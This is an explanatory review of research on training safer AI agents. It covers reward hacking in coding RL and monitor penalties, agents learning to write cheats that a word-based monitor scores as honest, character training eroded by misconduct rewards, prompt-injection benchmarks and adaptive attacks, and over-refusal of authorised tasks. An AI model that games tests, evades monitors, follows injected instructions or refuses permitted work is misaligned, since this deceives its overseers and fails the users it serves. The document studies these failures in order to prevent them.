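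A penalty for cheating counts as a safety term even though nobody in this example asks for anything harmful, because it depends on how the agent passed the tests, not on whether it passed. The worry is that a model that learns to cheat on tests will go on to cheat or misbehave in other ways. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models that learned simple hacks moved on to more complex ones, and some became misaligned in other ways. It also mentions reward hacking as a suggested explanation for the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

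### A monitor score subtracted from the reward

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems. The agent has up to three turns. If its program fails a visible test, it sees the input, the expected output and its own output, and can try again. It cannot edit the tests, so cheating here means writing the expected outputs into the program or treating the test inputs as special cases. The reward is:

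reward = tests passed (1 or 0) − weight × monitor score (0 to 1)

The monitor, HackTrace, is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states while it writes code. It reads them from the model being trained, whereas Yang and colleagues' penalty for search agents uses a frozen copy. This adds almost no computation, but training can change the hidden states that the monitor reads. The main comparison is with a self-report probe, which runs the model again on the finished code, followed by a question about whether it responded truthfully and the fixed answer "Yes". The probe then classifies the hidden state at the end.

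Both monitors learned from the untrained model's attempts, which GPT-5.4 had labelled as cheating or honest. The cheating examples included attempts that failed. In a separate experiment where the agent could edit the tests, Jiang and colleagues trained seven detectors only on cheating that had worked. Six of them rated cheating attempts as less suspicious, on average, than honest work on the same problem. A penalty based on such a detector could punish honest failure more than failed cheating.

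Training used GRPO for 120 steps, each with eight attempts at one problem. Every 20 steps, the agent attempted 60 held-out problems, and GPT-5.4 judged whether its passing solutions were honest. The table averages the results of these tests over steps 20 to 120. "Cheating" is the percentage of passing solutions that cheat, and "honest" is the percentage of all attempts that pass without cheating. In the rows marked "some wrong", some training problems have a visible test with a wrong expected answer, so no honest solution can pass.

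| Training tests | Weight | Runs per penalty | Cheating: none / HackTrace / self-report | Honest: none / HackTrace / self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 11 | 85.1 / 4.7 / 3.8 | 8.3 / 28.7 / 26.7 |
| Correct | 2 | 8 | 85.1 / 2.4 / 15.5 | 8.3 / 28.7 / 29.2 |
| Some wrong | 10 | 16 | 81.6 / 2.7 / 4.4 | 8.2 / 27.4 / 28.5 |
| Some wrong | 1 | 16 | 81.6 / 29.8 / 38.8 | 8.2 / 23.1 / 20.7 |
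| Some wrong | 0.5 | 16 | 81.6 / 81.3 / 52.5 | 8.2 / 9.5 / 17.3 |

Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions involve cheating. The upper figure comes from a setting that let the model drift further from its starting point. At a weight of 10, either penalty lowers this share to under 5% and more than triples the rate of honest passes. Some honest passes are still incorrect. Under strong penalties, only 16–17% of attempts are honest and also pass a set of hidden tests, compared with 3–6% without a penalty.

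The cheating rate without a penalty is hard to generalise from because the prompt included an instruction to pass "by any means necessary" and a statement that printing the expected outputs would count as success. When Jiang and colleagues removed this permission, the untrained model's cheating rate fell from 22% of attempts to 0.9%. The experiment shows that a penalty can override an explicit invitation to cheat, but it is weaker evidence of how often cheating would emerge in training without that invitation.

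The weight matters because a detected cheat can still earn a higher reward than a failed attempt. At a weight of 1, HackTrace gave cheating solutions that passed an average score of 0.89 and failed attempts 0.05. Their rewards were 0.11 and −0.05, so on a problem the agent could not solve, cheating still earned more than failing. With the same scores, failing would earn more at weights above about 1.2. This doesn't explain why HackTrace did worse than the self-report probe at a weight of 0.5, even though it penalised cheating more heavily than the probe did. Jiang and colleagues have no explanation for that either.

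HackTrace's advantage at a weight of 2 is doubtful because the self-report penalty's cheating rate is 2.8% over four runs in the appendix but 15.5% over eight runs in the main table.

### What changed after step 120

Jiang and colleagues continued some of the runs with weak penalties, again with some wrong tests in training. The first row for each weight repeats the results above.

| Weight | Steps | HackTrace: cheating / honest (runs) | Self-report: cheating / honest (runs) |
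|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–120 | 29.8 / 23.1 (16) | 38.8 / 20.7 (16) |
| 1 | 140–240 | 0.7 / 29.3 (6) | 37.5 / 14.4 (8) |
| 1 | 260–360 | 0.0 / 21.3 (6) | 50.9 / 12.5 (6) |
| 0.5 | 20–120 | 81.3 / 9.5 (16) | 52.5 / 17.3 (16) |
| 0.5 | 140–240 | 94.8 / 3.4 (5) | 40.9 / 8.7 (5) |

At a weight of 1, there was no clear difference between the two penalties over the first 120 steps. HackTrace's cheating rate was 8.9 points lower, but the 95% interval ran from 36.3 points lower to 17.6 points higher. By steps 260–360, the gap was about 51 points, so stopping at step 120 would have hidden a large difference.

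The size of that gap is very uncertain. The self-report penalty's 50.9% has a 95% interval of 17.5% to 83.8%, so the individual runs must have ended far apart. The main text describes six pairs of runs, but the appendix pairs only four by random seed, and the interval for their difference is 1.1 to 100 points. Fewer than half of the original runs continued, so some of the change between rows may also be due to which runs continued.

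The 0.0% cheating rate doesn't show whether the agents would still cheat on a problem whose tests no honest solution can pass, because all the held-out problems had correct tests. Longer training also doesn't always favour HackTrace, since at a weight of 0.5 it raised HackTrace's cheating rate to 94.8%.

The runs with a weight of 10 and only correct tests show a different kind of late change. Jiang and colleagues had since completed their labels, adding 8,413 cheating attempts that an early filter had missed, and retrained both monitors. They also tried penalties from two monitors that take less compute, one a classifier that uses simple features of the finished code and the other a classifier that uses only its words. Each cell gives cheating and honest percentages as before, with the number of runs in brackets.

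| Penalty | Steps 20–120 | Steps 140–240 | Steps 260–360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTrace, complete labels | 1.5 / 30.8 (16) | 0.5 / 24.5 (12) | 0.8 / 19.9 (9) |
| Self-report, early labels | 3.8 / 26.7 (11) | 1.6 / 17.4 (8) | 0.6 / 6.2 (8) |
| Self-report, complete labels | 3.9 / 32.8 (16) | 1.1 / 29.3 (12) | 0.5 / 26.2 (11) |
| Code features | 2.5 / 34.8 (12) | 1.2 / 33.3 (8) | – |
| Words only | 4.7 / 29.0 (17) | 19.8 / 14.6 (7) | – |

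The self-report probe with early labels produced a low cheating rate, but the agents had mostly stopped submitting code. In ten runs that Jiang and colleagues followed to step 360, the share of empty solutions rose from 41% at step 120 to 90%, probably because the probe also penalised honest work. Late in the first 120 steps, honest passing solutions earned 1 point for passing but lost an average of 1.99 points to the probe, compared with 0.05 under HackTrace.

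Retraining the probe on complete labels prevented this collapse, so the problem was that version of the probe, not self-report probes in general. The 50.9% at a weight of 1 also came from a probe trained on early labels, so it may not hold for the retrained probe. Jiang and colleagues report no long run with the retrained probe at that weight.

The word-based monitor failed in the opposite way. After 120 steps it seemed nearly as good as the others, but between steps 121 and 240, 46% of the passing solutions in training involved cheating. The model had learned to write cheating solutions that the monitor scored as honest. The classifier based on code features remained effective, and it kept more honest passes than HackTrace, with only slightly more cheating. Up to step 240, reading hidden states had no clear advantage over a simple check of the code for this kind of cheating.

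Short runs therefore predicted fairly reliably what a strong penalty from a good monitor would do, since cheating was low by step 120 and stayed low. They were much less reliable for predicting the effects of weak penalties, which monitors would keep working, and honest success, which kept falling under HackTrace even though cheating did not return.

### Interventions that held and what they cost

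Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems, using prompts that did nothing to encourage cheating. The model gave one response per problem and had no tools, so it is not an agent in the sense used here. It earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. A flaw in the setup let the model replace the function that runs the tests with its own, and it learned to do this in all ten runs without a monitor.

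Each run lasted 400 steps with 256 responses per step, or 102,400 responses in total. Jiang and colleagues' longest runs lasted 360 steps but contained only 2,880 attempts, fewer than the number of responses in twelve steps here. Step counts therefore can't be used to compare the length of runs across studies.

Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking if cheating responses outnumber correct ones, or if correct answers fall below half the original rate. They measure honest success on held-out problems with the flaw removed.

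| Intervention | Effect on cheating | Honest success or other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty from a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception | Most runs still hack | Slightly below the untrained model |
| Penalty from a judge model, Qwen3 235B | Most runs still hack | 12.7%, slightly above the untrained model |
| Penalty from a more capable judge, GLM 5.1 | Less hacking than with Qwen3 235B | 19.4% |
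| Probe penalty in proportion to its score, at double weight | Stronger suppression | 40% of runs collapse into wrong answers |
| Leaving out responses that the monitor flags | Probe: some hacking remains; judge: no benefit | Fewer responses to learn from |
| Penalty from a probe trained on three earlier hacking runs | No hacking when those runs are repeated; suppressed in seven new ones | Requires unmonitored runs first |
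| Easier training problems, no monitor | 60% of runs hack instead of 100% | Success about four points higher than with hard problems |

A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it worked. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were almost equally accurate on a fixed set of responses (85.7% and 85.2%), but GLM 5.1 stayed more accurate during training. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed the real probe and judge, because random errors have no pattern that the agent can learn to exploit.

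The arithmetic for the 90% monitor shows why that can be enough. With a penalty of 3 points, cheating earns 0.5 if the monitor catches it and 3.5 if it doesn't, so it averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. At the point when hacking would otherwise increase sharply, an honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so it averages 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55. False alarms on 10% of attempts reduce that by 0.3, to 1.25. This is more than cheating earns, but if the model could solve only 20% of the problems, honest attempts would also average 0.8. This may partly explain why easier problems reduce hacking.

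Leaving out flagged responses worked less well than penalising them. Even with perfect labels, the model learned to hack in four of ten runs. The labels flagged a response only if its cheating succeeded and its solution was wrong, so the model could still learn to overwrite the tests from responses that did so but also contained a correct solution. HackTrace's labels, which also count failed attempts, address part of this problem.

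Like HackTrace, the probe trained on earlier hacking runs learned from the same model working on the same kind of problem, which may be why both did better than the probe trained on unrelated deception. Similar training data isn't enough, though, since Jiang and colleagues' word-based monitor also had it. The new probe also lost some reliability in the seven new runs, where it scored the trained model's hidden states 0.32 lower than the original model's for the same text.

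Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance. They extended only the runs on easier problems, from 400 to 800 steps, and the results changed little, so it is unknown whether the results of the monitored runs on hard problems would also last to 800 steps.

### Good conduct under a reward for misconduct

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model trained in good conduct beforehand would resist a flawed reward without any monitor. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution of five rules, which included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. This character training used synthetic documents about the rules, example answers that followed them, and 60 steps of GRPO with a judge that checked answers against the constitution.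 They then trained the model with rewards for breaking the rules.

In the coding experiment, every training environment could be passed by cheating. Training raised the original gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate from 3% to 38% on a held-out benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass them only by cheating. The character-trained models also learned to cheat. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution, with a reward for good answers, did not reduce the cheating. The questions were single-turn conversations, and what the models learned from them did not carry over to the coding tasks.

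A second experiment rewarded answers to harmful requests written in a particular style. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. Character training had only delayed the change, which a test at step 60 alone would not have shown. Also rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, with harmful answers at 65% after 120 steps. The constitution's rule against harm does not seem to explain the delay, because a model whose constitution lacked that rule learned to give harmful answers about as slowly.

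Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% of the original model's. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a monitor could look for such reasoning. But in the coding experiment, monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats on one of the two benchmarks, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to recognise.

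The character-trained models kept some of their good conduct outside the behaviour that the reward favoured. After the coding training, they still gamed single-turn writing tasks about half as often as the original model. After the harmful-request training, their rate of lying on an honesty test barely rose, while the original model's rose. These results come from one character-training run per constitution, and the rewards for misconduct were deliberately extreme.

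Kang and colleagues' computer-use agent kept nearly all of its caution, but it had few chances to gain reward by being careless. Khursheed and colleagues' models had such chances throughout training and lost their restraint on the behaviour that was rewarded. Earlier safety training seems to last when the later reward neither encourages nor discourages the behaviour it taught. When the later reward favours the opposite behaviour, the developer has to change that reward, for instance by adding a penalty large enough that cheating scores lower than failing.

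## Judging the reported gains in safety and losses in task success

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), MOSAIC, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, reduces harmful behaviour by up to 50% without lowering success on benign tasks. Harmful behaviour did fall by that much in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed also fell, from 90% to 84%. Phi-4's harm score rose. Each study reports many measures, so it is easy to pick two that look good.

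The table gives one measure of harm and one of task success for each study, before any training and after all of it. Figures are percentages unless marked otherwise, and BFCL is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The table omits the coding studies because they compare training with and without a penalty, rather than results before and after training.

| Study | Model | Harm (lower is better) | Task success (higher is better) |
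|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | Unnamed 7B | InjecAgent, attack success: 36.8 → 28.3 | BFCL-Live: 75.2 → 54.7 |
| Loye and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Agent-SafetyBench, unsafe: 61.1 → 16.3 | BFCL, Live and non-Live: 83.7 → 79.5 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | AgentHarm, harm score: 18 → 9 | Agent Security Bench, no attack: 90 → 84 |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | Qwen3.5-4B | Agent-SafetyBench, unsafe: 65.6 → 40.7 | AgentDojo, no attack: 77.2 → 53.0 |
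| CorrGRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | AgentDojo, fixed attacks: 11.3 → 1.3 | AgentDojo, no attack: 38.1 → 85.7 |
| ARLAS | Gemma3 12B | Leaks to the final attacker: 55 → 37 | Web tasks, no attack: 38 → 56 |
| CoER | Qwen3.5-9B | Adaptive attacks: 41.3 → 0.2 | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, no attack: 77.9 → 80.5 |
| AgentSafeEvo | Qwen3-8B | Agent-SafetyBench, unsafe: 49.1 → 17.8 | BFCL: 66.1 → 66.0 |
| SafeSearch | Qwen2.5-7B | StrongREJECT, harmful answers: 27.3 → 3.3 | HotpotQA: 28.1 → 39.8 |
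| Lan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | PrivacyLens, adjusted leakage: 52.4 → 33.9 | Helpfulness out of 3: 1.99 → 2.08 |
| Kang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | OS-BLIND, harmful outcomes: 95.0 → 35.7 | OSWorld: 41.8 → 54.2 |

No two rows are directly comparable. Loye and colleagues and AgentSafeEvo come closest. Both start from Qwen3-8B, test it on Agent-SafetyBench and end within two points of each other. But one study rated 61.1% of the untrained model's trajectories unsafe and the other 49.1%, and their BFCL scores for that model differ by almost 18 points. They must have run the model or the tests differently, so the small gap after training doesn't show which method is better. CorrGRPO and CoER both use AgentDojo tasks, but CorrGRPO's attacks are fixed, while CoER's adapt to the agent. The reliable comparisons are between versions trained within one study, such as those trained with Loye and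 colleagues' three rewards.

Task success rises by more than ten points in four rows: CorrGRPO, ARLAS, SafeSearch, and Kang and colleagues. In each case the training also taught the skill that the test measures, which could hide a loss in task success caused by the safety term. A better baseline is an agent trained on the same tasks without that term, as in the SafeSearch study.

### Six checks on a reported result

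1. Does the test resemble the training data? CorrGRPO's agent trained on AgentDojo cases, and its task success on AgentDojo more than doubled. On Agent Security Bench, which it did not train on, task success fell by five points. The second result is a better guide to how it would do elsewhere.

2. Does asking or refusing count as safe? Sha and colleagues count a request for confirmation as resisting the attack on InjecAgent. On their public benchmark of user-side threats, they treat any direct tool call as a failure, on the grounds that an agent should not act on these prompts. If that benchmark is Agent-SafetyBench, this is wrong for the 735 cases that an agent can fulfil safely. An agent that asked before every action would get a perfect score on both tests.

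3. Did harm fall because the agent does less? A rough way to tell is to calculate what stopping at random would achieve. The AgentDoG 1.5 agent completes 69% as many AgentDojo tasks as it did before training. If it had simply stopped on a random 31% of tasks, attack success on AgentDojo would have fallen from 10.5% to about 7.2%. It fell to 2.8%, so inactivity alone doesn't explain the gain.

4. Did the study measure task success on ordinary multi-turn work? For task success, Loye and colleagues report only single-turn parts of BFCL. The AgentDoG 1.5 agent improved on such a test while losing 24 points on AgentDojo, so the four-point loss for Qwen3-8B could hide a larger loss on longer tasks.

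5. Who was the judge? In SafeSearch, the judge that supplied the reward also graded the results, and only the safety gain held up under a second judge. Where possible, a program that checks the final state of the environment is better, because an agent can't improve its score by wording its answer well.

6. How many training runs were there? No row clearly averages over several. The fall in harmful outcomes that Kang and colleagues report, 59 points on 300 tasks, is far too large to be an accident of which tasks the benchmark contains. The contribution of their final reinforcement-learning stage to OSWorld is less certain. It added 4.5 points, or 16 tasks out of 361, and the standard error of such a difference is about 3.7 points if the task outcomes are independent. Neither calculation covers variation between training runs, which was huge in some of the HackTrace coding experiments.

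### Fixed attacks and tool names

A result can pass all six checks and still be misleading if the benchmark's attacks are too easy. Most prompt injection benchmarks use attacks written in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to improve each injection over a few rounds. The model is given earlier injections and their success rates, suggests what kind of defence might be in use, and writes a new injection. It has no access to the agent's parameters and isn't told which defence is running.

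The AutoDojo paper tested ten defences on five models and found that fixed attacks often make a defence look much stronger than it is. PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text for injections, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded against it. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks on that agent near zero. Only one, Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, also withstood the adaptive attacks.

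The CoER experiments showed the same gap in an agent trained with GRPO on fixed attacks. The 1.3% in CorrGRPO's row comes from fixed attacks only, so a determined attacker would probably succeed much more often.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user doesn't specify the action, for example by asking the agent to do whatever an email says. They note that people often delegate tasks without spelling out every detail, so a benchmark of precise requests would understate the risk in ordinary use.

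The names of the tools matter too. One of the attacker's tools in Agent Security Bench is called DNSPoisoning, which fairly strongly hints that it is malicious. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) replaced such names with neutral ones, such as DNSConfiguration, and kept the attacker's goal, the task and the scoring the same. On two other benchmarks, they gave alarming names to tools that had neutral ones. In total, they ran agents 28,904 times.

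| Benchmark | Change of name | Model | Change in attack success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | Alarming to neutral | GPT-5-mini | +11.67 |
| Agent Security Bench | Alarming to neutral | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.21 |
| MCPTox | Neutral to alarming | GPT-5-mini | −11.00 |
| MCPTox | Neutral to alarming | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.11 |
| AgentDojo | Ordinary to alarming | GPT-4o-mini | −0.50 |

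In a control experiment on MCPTox, giving the tool a neutral new name, matched to the alarming one in length and capitalisation, lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-5-mini by 8.54 points, most of the 11.00-point drop seen with the alarming name. Alarming words making the agent careful may therefore explain only part of that drop. On AgentDojo, the alarming names hardly affected attacks but lowered success by 5.36 points on the ordinary tasks that needed the renamed tool.

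These shifts are as large as some of the gains from training. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, direct injection on Agent Security Bench fell from 55% to 42% for Qwen2.5-7B. The tool names were presumably the same before and after training, so they alone can't explain the fall. But training may have made the agent warier of suspicious names, which a real attacker would avoid. Rerunning the trained agent with neutral names would show how much of the gain remains.

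### Matched pairs of authorised and unauthorised tasks

Most of these benchmarks can't show whether an agent stops for the right reason, because their harmful and harmless tasks differ in many ways at once. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, built 1,000 families of four tasks that share the same tools and workflow:

- an ordinary task that is plainly allowed
- a task that looks risky but is authorised
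- a task that looks routine but is unauthorised
- an openly harmful task

The facts that determine whether an action is allowed may appear only once the agent has started work. In a hypothetical version of the file-deletion task, the user asks the agent to wipe a folder of security logs, and a policy file in the folder shows that an administrator has approved the deletion. In the matching unauthorised task, the user asks the agent to tidy the folder, and the policy file shows that the logs are under a legal hold.

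A language model simulates the tools, and judge models score the trajectory and the final state. Human reviewers confirmed the intended contrast between the authorised and unauthorised versions in 98.0% of the families they checked. The table shows six of the 17 systems tested.

| System | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed, % | Routine-looking unauthorised tasks handled safely, % |
|---|---|---|
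| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4 | 99.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" | 90.2 | 66.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6 | 78.7 |

GPT-5.5 would look almost perfect on a benchmark that measured only harm, but it fails more than 70% of the authorised tasks. The two versions of Qwen3.8-27B suggest that such failures come mostly from caution, since the "uncensored" version completes 90.2% of the authorised tasks and the model is therefore clearly able to do them. SmolLM3-3B's 78.7% seems to come largely from incompetence, since the model can hardly complete anything.

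The scores depend on the judge models, which agree only approximately with people. Human and automatic scores were within one point of each other in 91.0% of helpfulness ratings, but the scale runs from 0 to 3 and a score of 2 is a pass, so a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail.

None of the training studies in the first table used this benchmark. A test like this would be especially informative about Loye and colleagues' agents, which trained mostly on harmful tasks.

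### Does defence training break agents?

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that it does. Li and Zhao tested models trained to resist prompt injection on 97 AgentDojo tasks, with at most ten steps per task. The tasks contained no real attacks, but each tool result had a 30% chance of including an attack-like phrase. If a model refused or produced a malformed action, the program prompted it to try again.

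The study examined three defences. StruQ fine-tunes a model on examples that mark instructions and data with separate tags. SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, and Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of SecAlign.

| Model | Defence | Valid first action, % | Tasks completed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6 | 63.9 |
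| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6 | 1.0 |

Failures on the first action are the most convincing evidence, because the agent has seen only its instructions and a harmless task by then, and nothing suspicious in a tool result can explain them. SecAlign models refused to use the tools in almost half of the tasks, and StruQ models mostly produced output that the program couldn't parse.

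The completion figures are harder to trust. In every row, the completed tasks and the tasks that ran out of steps add up to 100%, so no task is counted as ending with a wrong answer. "Completed" may therefore mean only that the agent declared itself finished. StruQ on Llama-3-8B had a valid first action in 22.7% of tasks but completed 80.4%, so it recovered from an invalid first action in at least 57.7% of all tasks. This conflicts with Li and Zhao's claim that early failures lead to loops from which the agent can't recover.

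A second claim, that the defences make models less secure, rests on a set of 289 attacks. The undefended Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of them, StruQ 37.4% and SecAlign 26.7%. However, Li and Zhao had selected 160 of these attacks because undefended models refused them and defended models didn't, and the other 129 because they got past several defences. This selection alone would make the defended models look worse. Li and Zhao acknowledge that the set can't estimate overall performance, but they still present the result in their abstract as a general loss of security.

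Task success doesn't always fall. Meta SecAlign's completion rate was only one point lower than that of the undefended Llama-3-8B, although that comparison uses a slightly older base model. In the SecOPD experiments, training Qwen3.6-27B with the same method left task success on AgentDojo at 92.8%.

The three defences also differ from most of the training in the first table, because they had no reward for completing tasks with tools. CoER and AgentSafeEvo had one, and their agents kept or slightly improved their scores on ordinary tasks. This suggests that developers can avoid most of the loss in task success by also rewarding agents for completing tasks during safety training.

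But a task reward doesn't always preserve task success. The version of the AgentDoG 1.5 agent trained only by reinforcement learning had such a reward and kept its score on AgentDojo, but its task success on the longer AgentDyn tasks fell from 49.4% to 19.4%. Loye and colleagues also found that direct preference optimisation left some models unable to call functions, which is the kind of breakdown that Li and Zhao describe. Defence training can break an agent, though it often doesn't, and tests of single function calls may not reveal the damage.

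### Can training settle whether an action is authorised?

Li and Zhao make a more fundamental objection in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026). They argue that a model can learn to recognise harmful text because it is harmful whoever asked for it, but that whether an action is harmful depends on facts outside the text of the action. These are what the user has authorised and whether the instruction came from the user or from an attacker. For example, the command to delete a user's account is the same string whether or not anybody approved the deletion.

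They define a safe action as one that does what the user wants, uses no more authority than the user granted, and isn't under an attacker's control. A score based on refusals doesn't measure the second condition. An agent that deletes one folder and an agent that uses a tool with access to the whole account have both "complied", though the second used more authority than the task required.

Li and Zhao conclude that no training on inputs and outputs can make actions safe, because the model has no access to what the user authorised. They want a program outside the model to compare each action with an explicit list of permissions and then allow it, narrow it or refer it to a person. Developers could then drop defence training and recover the lost ability, because the program would keep actions safe.

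The logic is sound if the relevant information is missing. If two situations look identical to the model and only one permits the deletion, training cannot make it choose correctly in both. But the information is often available. A user who asks the agent to delete logs older than ninety days has set a limit, and a policy file may contain others.

Yang and colleagues' matched tasks allow a rough test of whether agents can tell authorised tasks from unauthorised ones. An agent that couldn't would act on both equally often. If it acted on 60% of each, it would complete at most 60% of the authorised tasks and block about 40% of the unauthorised ones, so its two scores would add up to about 100 at most. The sum is above 100 for 16 of the 17 systems, and 158 for Kimi K3. Judging tasks by appearance can't explain this, because the authorised tasks are the ones that look risky. An agent might also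 fail at an unauthorised task before doing any harm, which would raise the sum, but the result is still strong evidence that models can use information about permission when they have it.

An agent can try to get the missing information. Sha and colleagues reward their agents for asking before sensitive actions and for following the answer. This teaches the model to find out what each user has authorised, without teaching it the authorisations themselves. Li and Zhao's argument doesn't rule this out. Their objection applies more strongly to AgentSafeEvo's agents, whose instructions forbid them to ask.

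Yang and colleagues left the agent unchanged and trained a small module that reads the trajectory so far and revises the agent's reasoning before its next action. Across ten systems, the module raised completion of authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safe handling of unauthorised ones by 5.4. The rise in both figures suggests that training can help an agent respect permissions. Yang and colleagues tested the module on their own benchmark, though, so it may do less well on other tasks.

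Checks outside the model have limits as well. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gave a computer-use agent 45 desktop tasks with harmless instructions, in which it could cause damage by taking a shortcut, such as overwriting an unrelated file. The agent completed 17 of the tasks (37.8%) unsafely. When the best guard model tested reviewed every action in advance, the agent still completed 15 (33.3%) unsafely, and the number of safe completions didn't change. The guard model had to judge each action from the instruction and the screen, so this isn't a test of the explicit permissions that Li and Zhao propose. Progent's resistance to AutoDojo's attacks is better evidence for their approach.

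Loye and colleagues recommend combining their training with runtime monitoring and human confirmation of high-impact actions. In the file-deletion task, a program could block every deletion outside the project folder, however badly the agent behaved. That rule wouldn't cover a log marked "keep" inside the folder, but a well-trained agent could ask before deleting it.

Li and Zhao might reply that defence training is still not worth the loss in task success if a program can block unauthorised actions. The "uncensored" Qwen3.8-27B would be a good test of this. It completes 90.2% of the risky-looking authorised tasks but handles a third of the unauthorised tasks unsafely, so the program would have to block those unsafe actions. Somebody would also have to write the permissions, and Li and Zhao say that how to do this for open-ended tasks is an unsolved problem. For example, if a user asks an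 agent to do whatever an email says, the program has very little information about which actions the user has authorised.

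## Size and length compared with frontier training

The agents in these experiments are smaller than those of the leading developers, train for fewer updates and act for fewer turns. A safety gain might persist when one of these is scaled up but not another, so it helps to consider them separately.

The developers of the most capable closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, generally don't publish parameter counts or the length of their reinforcement-learning runs, so figures for large-scale training have to come from the developers of large open-weight models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the model's agent training in some detail. DeepSeek reports that the model matches closed frontier models on standard agent benchmarks but trails the largest models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Closed developers may well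 train on an even larger scale.

### What large developers disclose

The table gives a ratio only where both sides have a comparable figure.

| Dimension | Academic experiments | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 8 billion (Qwen3-8B) | 552 billion | 69 |
| Parameters used for each token written | 8 billion (Qwen3-8B) | 16 billion | 2 |
| Longest attempt | 5,000 response tokens (Agarwal and colleagues) | 1 million tokens, including prompts and tool results | – |
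| Tasks | 2,353 (Loye and colleagues) to 91,372 (Zhan and colleagues) | Automated production from real workflows and public code | – |
| Attempts | About 56,000 (Loye and colleagues) to 307,000 (AgentSafeEvo) in a whole run | Millions of sandboxes at the same time | – |
| Updates | At most 100 (Kang and colleagues) to 430 (CoER) | Several runs, one after another | – |
| Hardware | Eight A800 GPUs for three and a half hours (Loye and colleagues) | More than 2,500 sandboxes on each machine that hosts them | – |

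The gap in parameters is much smaller when counting only those used for each token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 69 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but uses only twice as many to write a token. This is because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, while Qwen3-8B uses all of its parameters. The earlier and larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 200 times as many as Qwen3-8B, and uses 49 billion per token, 6 times as many. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), another open-weight family, has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token.

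A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can run commands without affecting anything outside it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the company's sandbox system, in which a single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes. If each trajectory needs one sandbox, such a job could simultaneously run more than half of the roughly 56,000 trajectories in Loye and colleagues' entire training run. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes thousands of sandboxes running in parallel, so the scale differs a lot even among large developers. The table gives no ratio because the number of sandboxes in use at one moment isn't the total number of trajectories.

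At 2,500 sandboxes per machine, two million would fill about 800 machines, in addition to the GPUs that train the model.

The training methods differ much less than the scale does. DeepSeek uses supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning that compares attempts within a group, as GRPO does, and then on-policy distillation. It claims no new algorithm and attributes essentially all of the gains from this stage to more varied and more reliable tasks. The academic experiments therefore use roughly the right kind of training, but on far less material.

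Like Loye and colleagues, DeepSeek has models write the training tasks. For coding, one agent designs a task and its checks, and another builds the environment and removes anything that gives away the solution. Several agents then attempt the task. An inspecting agent looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes what it finds. A developer could presumably add safety criteria to the same checks. However, judging an attempt with hundreds of tool calls would cost much more than judging one of Loye and colleagues' attempts, which have at most four turns.

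Academic and frontier training also differ in the variety of scaffolds they use, which parameter counts don't capture. A scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its instructions and tools and runs its tool calls. DeepSeek trains the same model in several scaffolds, including different versions of Claude Code, while the academic agents mostly learn in one. Agarwal and colleagues' agents, for example, learn to refuse by calling a special tool, and it is unclear how they would behave in a scaffold without that tool.

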